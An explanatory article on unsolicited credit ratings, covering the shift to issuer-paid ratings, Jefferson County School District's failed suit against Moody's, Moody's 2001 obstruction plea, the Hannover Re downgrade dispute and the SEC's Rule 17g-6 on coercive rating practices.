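# Unsolicited Ratings as Discipline or Retaliation by Certifiers

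## Who pays for a credit rating, and what makes one unsolicited (1909–1990s)

An unsolicited rating is a grade that a certifier publishes without the graded party requesting it or, usually, paying for it. The term comes from credit rating, which judges how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, as does most of the evidence on the practice. Defenders argue that unsolicited ratings act as a check on a market in which borrowers pay for their own grades and can look for the most lenient agency. Critics think agencies use them to punish borrowers who decline to buy a rating. Since about 2023, people who test AI models without the developer's cooperation have faced a similar dispute.

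An issuer is a company, a government or a special-purpose vehicle that borrows money by selling bonds. In *Procedures and Methodologies Used to Determine Credit Ratings*, a 2019 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Moody's describes its ratings as forward-looking opinions about relative credit loss. They cover both the chance that a bond will default and the share of their money that its holders would then lose. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, hold more than 90 per cent of the market, according to *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013). Moody's rated a record $6.6 trillion of debt in 2025, according to its *4Q25 Prepared Remarks*.

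Langohr (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, calls ratings experience goods, meaning that investors can judge their quality only with time, and even then only roughly. One default among Baa1 bonds proves little, so an investor has to compare the default rate of a large group of them with the rate the grade implied. An agency therefore depends on its reputation, and an issuer that thinks its grade is unfairly low has no quick way to prove it.

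### Grades and notches

S&P and Fitch grade from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, for default. Moody's equivalent grades are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B and so on, ending at C. Plus and minus signs, or the numbers 1 to 3 at Moody's, divide most letter grades into three. Each step on this finer scale, such as from A2 to A3, is called a notch. *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings* (Gibert, 2020) converts S&P's scale into numbers, from 0 for default to 21 for AAA.

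Bonds rated BBB- or above (Baa3 or above at Moody's) are "investment grade", and those rated BB+ or below are speculative grade, or junk. Cantor and Packer (1994), in *The credit rating industry*, found that ratings ranked issuers accurately by default risk, but that the meaning of a given letter changed over time and differed between agencies.

Issuers care about ratings because a good one lowers the interest they must offer, widens the pool of investors who may buy, or both (Smith and Walter, *Rating Agencies*, 2001). In an invented example, a company sells $500 million of ten-year bonds, and investors want an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest for each notch down. The company pays 5.0 per cent, or $25 million a year, if it is rated A2, and 5.2 per cent, or $26 million a year, if it is rated A3. The lower rating therefore costs it an extra $1 million a year, or $10 million over the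 life of the bonds.

How much a one-notch downgrade costs an issuer depends on market conditions and on where on the rating scale it happens. The worst is the drop from BBB- to BB+, which takes a bond below investment grade. By 1936, US bank regulators had barred banks from investing in such bonds, so an issuer that fell below the line lost banks as buyers.

### From selling manuals to charging issuers

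John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, followed by Poor's Publishing (1916), Standard Statistics (1922) and Fitch (1924), according to White's *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry*. These agencies rated bonds without asking the issuers and sold the ratings to investors in printed manuals. The railroads and utilities they rated paid nothing. Langohr therefore describes every rating before the 1970s as unsolicited, and says the model fit the agencies' status in the United States as publishers protected by press freedom.

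Around 1970 the large agencies began to charge the issuers. The change went deep: by 1987 issuers' fees supplied nearly 80 per cent of S&P's revenue, according to Langohr. (Some raters kept to the old model. White (2009) counted three smaller ones registered in the United States that still lived on investors' fees.)

Historians give several reasons, some weightier than others. One is copying. Cheap photocopiers spread in the 1960s, and investors who had not bought a manual could get the grades from a friend or a library. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It threatened the whole business because an agency cannot recover the money it spends producing a rating from people who read it for free. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They find that payment by investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free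 riding, but otherwise yields too little rating.

A second reason is that issuers came to want ratings more. In 1970 the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt). Until then a well-known name had been enough to borrow in that market. Afterwards investors stopped renewing loans even to sound companies, which became willing to pay for proof that they were sound.

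White also points to regulation. Since the 1930s banks, and later insurers, had needed to heed ratings, so issuers who wanted to sell to them needed a grade. White suggests that the agencies were slow to notice this captive market. The bank rule can't explain the timing by itself, since it was more than thirty years old when the agencies began charging issuers. The SEC's best-known contribution can't explain it either, because it came in 1975, after the fees had begun. The SEC created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) and tied the capital requirements of securities dealers to the grades of the agencies in it, which strengthened issuers' need for a rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch.

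Copying and Penn Central fit the dates better. Langohr also offers a more general reason why issuers came to pay. Investors can buy many other bonds if one is unrated, so no single rating is worth much to any of them, while the issuer has only its own bonds to sell.

The switch to charging issuers gave the word "unsolicited" its meaning. When no issuer requested or paid for a rating, the word would have described every rating on the market. Once most issuers did both, the ratings that agencies still published without a request or payment became a separate and suspect class. Moody's still defends them in the language of the manuals, reserving the right "as a publisher of opinions about credit" to rate issuers who have not asked.

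### Request, payment and participation

In a 2007 policy quoted by Fulghieri and colleagues, S&P defines an unsolicited rating as one it publishes "without the request of the issuer or its agent". The definition depends only on whether there was a request. People tend to confuse this with whether the issuer paid, or whether it participated by supplying information that the public does not have.

The three usually go together, but not always. Agencies have often used "public information rating" as another name for an unsolicited rating. Langohr warns that the two are not the same, because some unsolicited ratings draw on private information and issuers have requested some ratings based only on public information. An issuer that expects to be rated anyway may well decide to talk to the analyst. Moody's invites every issuer to take part and uses "unsolicited" and "non-participating" as separate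 labels. Capital Intelligence Ratings (2026), a smaller agency, also discloses solicitation and participation separately.

Whether an issuer pays for a rating can also change after the rating is published. Under Moody's *Best Practices Guidance for the Credit Rating Process* (2010), the agency would neither seek nor accept a fee for its analysis from an issuer for at least one year after publishing an unsolicited rating, but the issuer could pay after that. The guidance used "unsolicited" only for an issuer's first rating. By 2019, Moody's also applied the term to ratings not "maintained at the request of" the issuer, so a company that had once requested a rating could later have an unsolicited one.

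To get a solicited rating from Moody's, an issuer first signs an agreement to supply financial reports and pay the fee. A commercial group handles fees, which analysts may not discuss. The issuer can show the lead analyst its forecasts, strategic plans and legal documents, which Moody's takes into account and keeps confidential. The analyst then recommends a rating to a committee, which decides by majority vote. Moody's tells the issuer the result, normally lets it check the draft announcement for errors and confidential information, and reconsiders only if the issuer brings material new information.

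A first-time applicant can still withdraw at this point. Smith and Walter report that applicants sometimes cancelled the request after learning what the grade would be, and that Moody's then did not publish it. From 2000, Moody's also sold issuers a confidential forecast of their grade for €75,000, according to Gibert, and S&P had a similar service.

These exits allow rating shopping, in which an issuer obtains opinions from several raters and publishes only the favourable ones. Investors then see only the grades the issuer has selected, even if every rater was honest.

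An agency starts an unsolicited rating itself. Moody's says it would consider doing so if the rating would inform the market, the amount of debt is large, the issuer or type of security is new, or the rating matters to other analysis that Moody's publishes. It must also judge that it has enough information. The committee works as it does for a solicited rating, and Capital Intelligence Ratings says its criteria and committee procedures are the same for both kinds. The issuer isn't charged, but it also has no request to cancel. If it hasn't taken part, the committee will probably be working from public documents.

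### Coverage and "hostile ratings"

The agencies explain unsolicited ratings as a service to investors. S&P's 2007 policy, as quoted by Fulghieri and colleagues, refers to meeting "the needs of the market for broader ratings coverage". An investor who wants to compare every large bank in a country has little use for a list that omits those that chose not to pay.

Langohr offers a commercial reason for issuing unsolicited ratings, which is quite persuasive for new agencies. No issuer will hire an agency without a track record, but a new agency can build one by rating issuers for free, much as a software firm gives away copies. Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency, started with more than 100 unsolicited ratings. Its president told banking regulators in 2001 that the firm would never have existed without them, although by then it avoided the practice where it could.

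The argument seems weaker for Moody's or S&P at home, where they were well known. Abroad they were newcomers too, and Langohr says all the major agencies used unsolicited ratings to enter the European market. Fitch changed its position over time. Alan Spen, one of its managing directors, once told American Banker that for Fitch a rating without a request "would be a rarity" (*Moody's to rate, evaluate deals without official issuer request*). But Gibert dates Fitch's unsolicited ratings from 2001, and Langohr thinks Fitch has probably issued more of them than any other agency.

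Issuers called these "hostile ratings". They complained that agencies used low, unrequested grades to punish companies that would not pay for a rating, and in the 1990s the accusation was mainly against Moody's. In a 2005 speech, Chester Spatt, then the SEC's chief economist, pointed out that a company has less reason to pay if an agency will rate it for free, so an agency that depends on fees appears to reduce its own income by issuing unsolicited ratings. Agencies may do so to widen their coverage or enter a market. Another explanation, which lends some support to the issuers' suspicion, is that free grades tend to be worse than paid ones, which gives companies a reason to pay. Unsolicited grades are lower on average in most of the groups that researchers have studied, but the averages alone don't establish the cause.

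### How common the practice was

Fulghieri and colleagues collected three earlier estimates and added their own. Poon's *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?* (2003) and Bannier, Behr and Güttler's *Rating opaque borrowers* studied borrowers outside the United States, while a 2004 paper by Gan studied the American market.

| Estimate | Period | What the figure covers | Unsolicited share |
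|---|---|---|---|
| Poon | 1998–2000 | International issuers with an S&P rating | 323 of 595 (54%) |
| Bannier and colleagues | 2000–2005 | Ratings of international issuers, from a fuller data set | 20–30% |
| Gan | 1994–1998 | Ratings of new US bond issues | about 22% |
| Fulghieri and colleagues | 2004–2011 | Ratings in an S&P database | about 10% |

These numbers are weak evidence of a steep decline, because Poon's is the outlier and comes from a small sample. Poon pooled three years of data on 265 firms in 15 countries, so the 595 "issuers" are probably yearly observations, in which a firm with an unsolicited rating in all three years counts three times. Bannier and colleagues used a more comprehensive set of foreign borrowers for a period that begins where Poon's ends, and found about half the share or less.

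Gan's figure is slightly different because, strictly, it counts unpaid ratings. Before 2004 the agencies did not typically disclose whether an issuer had requested its rating, so Gan inferred this from the fees that issuers paid. The figure also covers new bond issues, so a company that borrowed often weighs more heavily than one that borrowed once.

The lowest of the four figures comes from S&P's own records after disclosure became usual, and it is the most direct evidence of who requested the ratings. Excluding Poon's sample, a fair estimate is that between a tenth and a third of ratings were unsolicited from the mid-1990s to 2011. Disclosed labels can change, however. In 2011 S&P reclassified the solicitation status of several governments to comply with European rules, which changed the count of unsolicited ratings without adding any new grades.

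## The school district that sued Moody's (1993–2001)

In October 1993, Jefferson County School District in Colorado, which had 84,000 students, sold bonds without hiring Moody's. While the sale was under way, Moody's published a discouraging comment on the bonds. The district called this retaliation and sued in federal court, but lost. Its complaint about a "hostile rating" probably also helped to prompt an antitrust investigation.

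### The sale of 20 October 1993

Most of what is known about the sale comes from *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, a May 1999 opinion by the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several nearby states. The district wanted to issue refunding bonds, which would replace some of its debt at a lower interest rate. It had used Moody's in the past, but this time it chose two other agencies, paid Moody's nothing and gave it no information about its current finances. Walsh (1996), in *Intense Scrutiny Taking Its Toll On the Municipal-Bond Industry*, names the two agencies as S&P and Fitch and puts the issue at $110 million.

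The bonds sold well at first, and investors soon placed orders for nearly all of them. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article in Rating News, its electronic service for subscribers and news agencies. The article disclosed that the district had not asked for a rating and that Moody's intended to assign one after the sale. It then described the outlook for the district's debt as "negative". (An outlook is an agency's view of the direction in which a grade may move, so Moody's had commented on the bonds without yet grading them.)

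Moody's cited the district's "ongoing financial pressures" as its reason. It wrote that these were due in part to the state's past underfunding of schools and to Amendment 1, a 1992 change to the Colorado constitution that required voters to approve certain tax increases. Within minutes, a Dow Jones news service repeated the phrase "negative outlook" to the market.

According to the district, orders then stopped and several buyers cancelled. It had to reprice the bonds at a higher interest rate to complete the sale, and it put its net loss at $769,000, or about 0.7 per cent of the amount borrowed. Walsh reports that the Salt Lake City schools had recently paid Moody's $7,000 to rate a $15 million issue. At the same price per dollar borrowed, Jefferson County would have paid about $51,000, a fifteenth of the loss it alleged. If issuers believed Moody's would treat them this way for choosing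 other agencies, buying its rating was cheaper.

The district said Moody's had published the article to punish it for choosing other agencies. It also said the article gave the false impression that it was based on current information, when the latest financial information the district had sent Moody's was more than a year old.

No court tested these allegations. Moody's asked the trial judge to dismiss the suit at the outset, and a judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The appeal judges made the same assumption. The case ended without a trial, so nobody had to prove why Moody's published when it did or that the article had driven the buyers away. The $769,000 is the district's own figure.

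### Moody's defence

Education Week reported in May 1996 that Moody's denied meaning to "ambush" the sale. Moody's already rated the district's older bonds, and Amendment 1 had created uncertainty for the investors who held them. Moody's said it owed those investors, and future ones, an analysis of the new issue. It also said it had heard of the sale only that morning.

Walsh's account largely supports Moody's claim about the short notice. The district decided not to tell Moody's about the new bonds until the day before the sale, when it sent an overnight letter asking the agency to remove its rating from an older issue. Moody's refused, saying that removing a rating at an issuer's request would break its commitment to investors.

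The letter weakens the district's position. If agencies removed ratings whenever issuers asked, rating shopping would be even easier. The short notice also gives an innocent explanation for the timing, since a warning does little for investors after they have bought. It is less clear why investors needed the negative outlook immediately but could wait for the grade.

The legal uncertainty that Moody's cited did exist. American Banker's *Amendment 1 vs. debt obligations* describes a lawsuit that supporters of the amendment brought against another Colorado district, Littleton. The district had pledged unlimited taxes to the holders of bonds issued before the amendment, and it had raised its property tax without a vote to make up for missing revenue. After a judge ruled for Littleton, S&P affirmed the AA ratings of four Colorado districts, including Jefferson County. A strong grade and a negative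 outlook can both be reasonable, but S&P evidently found the amendment less worrying than Moody's did.

### Why "negative outlook" was not provably false

The district sued in the autumn of 1995 for injurious falsehood (publishing something untrue that damages another's business) and for intentional interference with its existing and prospective contracts.

Judge William Downes ruled twice, so accounts of the trial court's decision give two dates. Education Week reported that he dismissed the district's original claims on 9 May 1996, while two antitrust claims were still pending. The published order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Jefferson Cty. School Dist. No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1997), is dated 4 April 1997. In that order, Downes granted Moody's motion to dismiss and refused to let the district add the antitrust claims, which ended the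 case in his court. The district then appealed.

Both courts relied on *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision about the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. A newspaper had suggested that a wrestling coach lied under oath. The Supreme Court held that, at least when a media company comments on a matter of public concern, it is liable only if its statement can be proved false. The justices refused to exempt everything labelled "opinion", because someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing Jones lied. The claim about the coach could be checked against transcripts of his testimony, so the First Amendment did not protect it.

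The Tenth Circuit described the resulting line using terms from a legal scholar, Kathryn Dix Sowle. A speaker can be liable for a deductive opinion, which states or implies something that evidence could disprove, but not for an evaluative opinion, which is a judgement that no evidence could prove false. In an earlier case, one court had found that the statement that a product "didn't work" could be tested. Another court had found that whether a product was worth its price could not be tested, because worth depends on personal judgement.

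The district had conceded that both of the pressures Moody's named, the amendment and the underfunding, were real. It argued that by calling the negative outlook "due in part" to them, Moody's implied that there were other problems, which the district hoped to show did not exist. The judges thought this was too speculative, because financial pressure on a school district can come from property values, labour costs, inflation, court rulings and much else. To prove the claim false, the district first had to name a particular problem and show that a reasonable reader would find it in the article, and it had not named one.

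The judges gave a different answer to the complaint that Moody's had implied the district was not creditworthy. They reasoned that one analyst might stress the new legal limits on taxation and another might stress rising property values, and that the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same bonds without either getting a fact wrong.

The complaint about old information was easier to check, because accounts are dated, but the district had not alleged that the information was out of date on the two matters Moody's discussed. Both were questions of state law and state funding, which an analyst could follow without the district's help. The complaint would have been stronger if Moody's had made a false statement about the district's cash reserves based on accounts from 1992.

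The judges left room for such a case. They wrote that phrases like "negative outlook" might lose their protection if an agency coupled them with specific factual claims. They noted that Moody's sells its opinions "much as a title attorney would sell a title opinion" (a lawyer's paid view of who owns a property) and had praised the opinions' "proven objectivity" in its brief. They said an agency whose opinion had materially false components should not escape liability by "raising the word 'opinion' as a shibboleth".

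Under this limit, a bare grade or a vague phrase gives an issuer almost nothing to disprove, unlike a rating report full of figures. Agencies can protect themselves better by stating accurate reasons, because courts have also protected harsh conclusions when readers could see the facts behind them. In this case, Moody's gave two accurate reasons and was vague about the rest.

### Motive and monopoly

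The district also challenged Moody's conduct, in addition to what it wrote, alleging a pattern of publishing negative ratings to retaliate against issuers who had hired someone else. The judges replied that this "conduct" consisted only of decisions to publish protected opinions at particular times.

They relied on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a 1988 case about an offensive parody. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact but still awarded damages to its target for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, explaining that the First Amendment protects speech even when the speaker acts from hatred or ill will. Otherwise, a critic whose opinion nobody could prove false might still have to convince a jury that their reasons for publishing it were good.

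Colorado law did not help the district either. A claim of interference with a contract requires the interference to be "improper", and motive is one of several factors courts consider. Colorado courts had found nothing improper in a lawful strike or in a business competitor's use of persuasion. The judges admitted that neither precedent involved a published opinion, but they thought the same principle applied.

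The judges had already assumed that Moody's acted out of revenge, so an internal memo proving it would not have saved these claims. The district needed to show that Moody's had made a false statement of fact.

The district's antitrust claims were more ambitious. Education Week reported that the district accused Moody's of using unsolicited ratings to shut competitors out of the market, and sought triple damages of at least $2.3 million. Byron Klapper, a managing director at Fitch, told Walsh that most issuers had to get two ratings, which had given Moody's and S&P "essentially a duopoly". Fitch was now breaking into the market. The district's theory was economically plausible, because an issuer that feared a bad report from Moody's would be less willing to hire Fitch for one of its two ratings.

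The district cited cases in which speech had contributed to antitrust violations. In one, a professional association had published an ethical code that banned engineers from competing on price. The Tenth Circuit answered that the offence was the engineers' conduct in following the code and refusing to bid against each other, and that expressing an opinion about competitive bidding would not have been enough.

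Another case the district cited, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), is closer to a hostile rating because it concerned a safety report used to undermine a competitor's product. The Tenth Circuit grouped it with the remaining cases and said that speech had not been the only means of restraining trade in them. The court could have drawn a simpler distinction, since the safety report was inaccurate and the district had identified nothing inaccurate in Moody's article.

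The court concluded that an antitrust claim cannot rest solely on protected speech. The district's claim rested on the article alone. The ruling leaves open whether an issuer could bring a claim against an agency that threatened it with a low grade unless it paid, because the threat would go beyond the published opinion. A German insurer later alleged more direct pressure, and Congress eventually passed a law on coercion by rating agencies.

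Agencies had strong protection for paid ratings too. FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed* describes how Orange County, California, sued S&P for more than $2 billion over ratings it had paid for. The trial court required the county to prove that S&P knew its ratings were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In June 1999 the county dropped the case in return for $140,000, a partial refund of its 1994 fees.

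### The Justice Department investigation

On 6 March 1996 the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice sent Moody's a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents or answers to questions. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Probes Rating Tactics at Moody's* that investigators wanted to know whether the agency used unsolicited ratings to pressure issuers into hiring it. Walsh thought Jefferson County's lawsuit might have prompted the inquiry.

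George Fasel, a spokesman for Moody's, called the idea that the company pressured issuers "unthinkable". He told the newspaper that the inquiry centred on how Moody's rated securities backed by mortgages and other assets, which would have made school bonds a side issue. The department said only that it was looking into possible anticompetitive practices in bond rating.

In March 1998, with the investigation still open, the Department of Justice urged the SEC to make agencies disclose which of their ratings were unsolicited. It argued that such ratings might be less accurate because agencies usually had less information when nobody had hired them. This was a much milder criticism than accusing them of coercion. Disclosure lets investors treat unsolicited ratings with caution, but it does little to protect issuers who fear receiving one.

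The department closed the investigation in 1999 without bringing an antitrust case. By then it had learned that Moody's had not handed over everything it should have. The criminal charge, the Department of Justice's *Information* (2001), alleged that on about 7 March 1996, the day after the demand arrived, a Moody's employee deliberately destroyed documents it covered. At least one other executive knew or should have known. According to the department's *Plea Agreement*, Moody's nevertheless certified that it had produced every required document, and it did not report the destruction until April 1998.

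Moody's pleaded guilty to one count of obstruction of justice on 10 April 2001, and the court fined it $195,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Moody's Investors Service Inc. Pleads Guilty to Obstruction of Justice* (2001). The maximum fine was $500,000. The company's *Form 10-Q* (2001) shows revenue of $180.2 million for the first three months of that year. At that rate, it took in $195,000 in less than two and a half hours.

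The same day, Moody's (2001) announced the resignations of three senior executives, including Douglas Watson, who ran the group that rated public borrowers such as school districts. NZ Herald's *Moody's Investors Service plead guilty* linked the resignations to the case. In its *Form 8-K* (2001), Moody's described the destruction to shareholders as "an isolated incident". Its chief executive, John Rutherfurd, said on the first-quarter earnings call (2001) that clients saw "no business implications from the settlement".

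Moody's pleaded guilty to obstruction, which had no bearing on whether its rating practice was lawful. It did not admit to pressuring issuers, and prosecutors did not charge it with doing so. The destruction is a reason for suspicion, since people seldom destroy documents that would help them, but the charge does not describe what the documents contained. The plea also did not clear Moody's of the original accusation. The government promised not to bring further charges over Moody's response to the demand, but the agreement did not protect the company from prosecution for other crimes.

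### Retaliation or a consistent opinion

Other Colorado districts had the same complaint as Jefferson County. Officials in Douglas County told Walsh that they had left Moody's out of a $30 million bond sale and that Moody's "said they were going to issue a rating anyway". The district spent more than $100,000 on bond insurance, which automatically gave its bonds the top grade. Gail Schoettler, a former state treasurer, said that several districts had avoided Moody's because it charged more or graded more harshly, but that Moody's had rated them anyway.

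Despite the resemblance, the order of events here differs from what Jefferson County alleged. Douglas County passed over Moody's because Moody's had already downgraded it, along with other Colorado districts, over the new tax limits. (Walsh dates the sale to 1991, which must be a mistake if Amendment 1 was the reason, because voters approved it in November 1992.) Since the downgrade came before Moody's lost the fee, it cannot have been punishment for the loss. Douglas County seems to have been looking for a more lenient agency, and a defender of unsolicited ratings would want Moody's to rate it anyway.

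The same may be true of Jefferson County. Moody's was worried about the effect of Amendment 1 across the state and might well have given the district a negative outlook even if the district had paid. But an agency can hold an honest opinion and still time its publication out of spite. To judge the timing, a court would have needed to know whether Moody's also published negative comments during bond sales by districts that had hired it.

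The evidence from outside Colorado is thin. In 1995 Moody's rated $1 billion of toll-road bonds in Orange County, although officials had not hired it. Wally Kreutzen, the toll-road agency's finance chief, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had pressured him, and added, "I got a free investment grade rating." Moody's therefore did not mark down every issuer that declined to pay, but this one case is little evidence of how it treated the others.

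Moody's kept rating districts that had left it, and at least one of them paid a substantial sum to limit the damage. Nobody showed that Moody's had lowered a grade because a district hadn't paid for a rating. A single bond sale could hardly have settled that, because nobody could observe how Moody's would have rated the same district as a paying client. Economists later studied the question by comparing many similar issuers, some of which had requested their ratings and some of which had not.

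## Hannover Re and the US ban on coercive rating practices (1998–2014)

Hannover Re, a German company that insures other insurance companies, said a Moody's official had told it that paying could help its rating. This accusation was more direct than Jefferson County's, which inferred retaliation from the timing of an article. Alec Klein of the Washington Post published Hannover Re's story in November 2004 in *Credit Raters' Power Leads to Abuses, Some Borrowers Say*. Senators discussed it at a hearing the following February, and the Senate Banking Committee's published record of the hearing, *Examining the Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets* (2006), reprints the article in full. Congress banned coercive rating practices in 2006.

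### The offer and the downgrades

An insurer's customers want to know whether it can pay their claims, so agencies publish financial strength ratings for insurers as well as rating their bonds. In 1998 Hannover Re was already paying six-figure sums each year to S&P and to A.M. Best, an agency that specialises in insurers. In the middle of the year Moody's wrote that it had decided to rate the company for free and looked forward to the day when Hannover Re would be willing to pay.

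Herbert Haas, then the finance chief, replied that he saw no "added value" in a third rating. By his account, a Moody's official told him that paying "could have a positive impact" on Hannover Re's grade. Haas told Klein that his first reaction was "This is pure blackmail", but that he then decided it was just business. S&P was ahead of Moody's in rating European insurers, and a company as large as Hannover Re would help Moody's catch up. Only Haas's side of the conversation is public, because Moody's declined to discuss Hannover Re for the article.

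Within weeks Moody's published an unsolicited financial strength rating of Aa2, one notch below S&P's. Haas was relieved. In July 2000 Moody's changed the outlook from stable to negative, and about six months later it lowered the rating to Aa3.

In autumn 2001 the chairman, Wilhelm Zeller, ran into a Moody's official at a conference in Monte Carlo and met him the next day. The official tried again to sell the rating, and pointed out that an analyst whom Hannover Re disliked had left Moody's. Zeller refused. Two months later Moody's cut the rating by two more notches, to A2, and in December 2002 it began a review for another downgrade. Haas advised Zeller to pay, arguing that nobody could win against a rating agency, but Zeller refused on principle.

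On 25 March 2003, Hannover Re (2003) announced that Moody's had lowered its financial strength rating from A2 to Baa1, with a negative outlook. The share price fell by about 10 per cent within hours, cutting the company's market value by roughly $175 million. S&P still rated the company AA and A.M. Best still rated it A+, and both agencies had seen its confidential plans. According to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Responds to Downgrade by Moody's* (2003), the company described these as each agency's second-highest rating and said it had held them for more than ten years.

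### Which rating fell to junk

Some later accounts say that Moody's cut Hannover Re by three notches from A2 to junk. That is impossible, because three notches below A2 is Baa2, which is still investment grade. Moody's changed two separate ratings in March 2003. The financial strength rating fell two notches to Baa1, also investment grade. The rating that fell three notches to junk was the one on the company's debt, which must therefore have started at Baa1 or lower. (Agencies often rate an insurer's bonds below its financial strength, because policyholders have a claim on its money before bondholders do.)

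The distinction matters because Hannover Re had apparently paid for one of the two ratings. Raymond McDaniel, the president of Moody's Investors Service, told the Senate Banking Committee that Hannover Re had paid for a bond rating it requested in 1999, when it wanted to borrow through a finance subsidiary. The financial strength rating began and remained unsolicited. Klein's article does not mention the paid rating.

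If McDaniel was right, and the paid rating was the one cut to junk, then Hannover Re was paying for the rating that Moody's cut most harshly in March 2003. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moody's simply marked down a company that wouldn't pay. It doesn't rule out retaliation, since an agency could punish a customer that buys one rating but refuses another, and the official in Monte Carlo was still trying to sell.

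### Moody's credit reasons

Moody's said it made the cut because Hannover Re had too much in reinsurance recoverables, the money a reinsurer expects to collect from other reinsurers that have taken on some of its risks. If those companies fail, the money may never arrive. Hannover Re had €6.3 billion of recoverables at the end of September 2002, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Reinsurance Firms Ratings Drift Lower* (2003). The company replied that 89 per cent of it was due from firms that S&P rated A or higher. It added that Moody's had used only public information, so the agency's rating was "considerably less well-founded" than the other two.

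Some investment analysts also questioned the downgrade. Damien Regent of UBS wrote that nothing new had become public to justify a cut of three notches. His criticism is fair because Moody's was working from public documents, although it had been reviewing the rating since December.

S&P's actions support Moody's rating change, at least in its direction. Hannover Re was paying S&P and showing it confidential data, yet S&P put ratings of the company's debt on watch in October 2002, before Moody's opened its own review, and lowered them in April 2003. ProgramBusiness' *Standard & Poor's Cuts Hannover RE Ratings* (2003) quotes the S&P analyst Simon Marshall, who cited the group's "high exposure to reinsurance recoverables", the same concern Moody's had raised three weeks earlier. The two agencies disagreed about how much this exposure mattered. S&P cut Hannover Re's subordinated debt by one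 notch, from A+ to A, five notches above the highest junk grade.

The whole industry was also in trouble. In March 2003 Moody's also downgraded the French reinsurer Scor and put Munich Re under review. S&P and A.M. Best downgraded Allianz, while Moody's left its Allianz ratings unchanged. The 2001 cut has an innocent explanation too, since the attacks of 11 September had just left reinsurers with enormous claims.

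In March 2003, Hannover Re publicly blamed the downgrade on Moody's pessimism about insurers and Moody's lack of inside information. The company's statement did not mention its refusal to pay. Moody's had improved the outlook by late October, according to Insurance Insider's *Moody rating angers Hannover Re* (2003). There is no sign that Hannover Re had bought anything in return.

Moody's clearly pressed Hannover Re to pay for a rating, and Haas had good reason to take the official's remark as an offer of a better rating for money. There is much weaker evidence that Moody's analysts then lowered the ratings because he refused.

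### The Senate hearing of February 2005

Sean Egan, who raised the case at the hearing, had an interest in it because his agency, Egan-Jones, earned its income from investors' fees and had been waiting since 1998 for the SEC to recognise it as an NRSRO. He told the Senate Banking Committee that Hannover Re had finally paid and that its outlook had then improved. Klein had reported the improvement but no payment. When Senator Charles Schumer pressed him, Egan admitted that he had not been involved and was relying on the article.

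McDaniel denied any link between payment and ratings. He said such a link would break the company's ethical rules and that, in his opinion, anyone responsible should be dismissed. Moody's had investigated the article's allegations internally, and he offered the committee the report.

The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, asked why any issuer would pay if an agency could rate it without its cooperation. Kathleen Corbet, the president of S&P, said her agency issued unrequested ratings only when an issue was large enough to interest the market and public disclosure was adequate. Stephen Joynt, the head of Fitch, said public information was nearly always enough for a competent agency to reach a reasonable conclusion. Both defended the quality of unsolicited ratings without explaining why issuers would pay.

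Egan's answer was self-interested, since none of his own agency's ratings were solicited. He saw nothing wrong with that because Egan-Jones had nothing to sell to the companies it rated. He thought the abuse came from agencies that rated a company for free while hoping to charge it later.

James Kaitz testified on behalf of issuers as head of the Association for Financial Professionals, whose members manage corporate borrowing. He said issuers often felt compelled to pay for ratings they had never requested, and that he was testifying himself because no member would risk its bond rating by doing so. If that fear was widespread, few victims of coercion would complain publicly, so a shortage of complaints would be poor evidence that agencies were behaving well.

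The hearing record also contains complaints about bills for unsolicited ratings. Senator Debbie Stabenow said that Michigan school districts had received such bills in the 1990s. Northern Trust, a large Chicago bank, told the SEC that agencies had billed it too, and that it had sometimes paid "in order to preserve goodwill". Fitch said it did not bill for unsolicited ratings.

Moody's estimated that less than 1 per cent of its ratings were unsolicited. Corporate officials and bankers told Klein that such figures were low because companies usually agreed to pay once an agency said it would rate them anyway. W. Bruce Jones said Moody's had written to European companies in the late 1980s, inviting them to take part in ratings that it planned to publish regardless. "The implied threat was there," he said. Jones had since joined Egan-Jones, so he too worked for a competitor.

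### What Congress and the SEC banned

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act became law in September 2006. It replaced the SEC's informal way of recognising NRSROs with a system of registration. It also added section 15E to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law on securities trading. Paragraph (i) of that section orders the SEC to prohibit rating practices that it finds "unfair, coercive, or abusive", and gives examples. The SEC did so in June 2007 with Rule 17g-6, which bars a registered agency from:

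- making a rating conditional on the issuer's purchase of another product, such as a confidential forecast of its grade, or threatening to do so;
- issuing a rating that departs from the agency's established methods because of whether the issuer buys the rating or anything else, or offering or threatening to do so;
- changing an existing rating, contrary to those methods, for the same reason, or offering or threatening to do so;
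- giving a structured finance deal a lower grade, refusing to rate it or withdrawing its rating unless the agency also rates some or all of the underlying assets, or threatening a lower grade or a withdrawal, if the purpose is anticompetitive.

The last ban concerns a dispute among the rating agencies. A bond may be backed by a pool of smaller securities, some of which only Fitch has rated. If Moody's gives the bond a lower rating for that reason, arrangers will learn to hire Moody's to rate the whole pool.

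The list does not prohibit an agency from publishing an unsolicited rating, giving a low one, or rating a company for free and later asking it to pay. The rule does not specifically mention the bills that Northern Trust and the Michigan schools complained about. Rules about labelling unsolicited ratings came separately.

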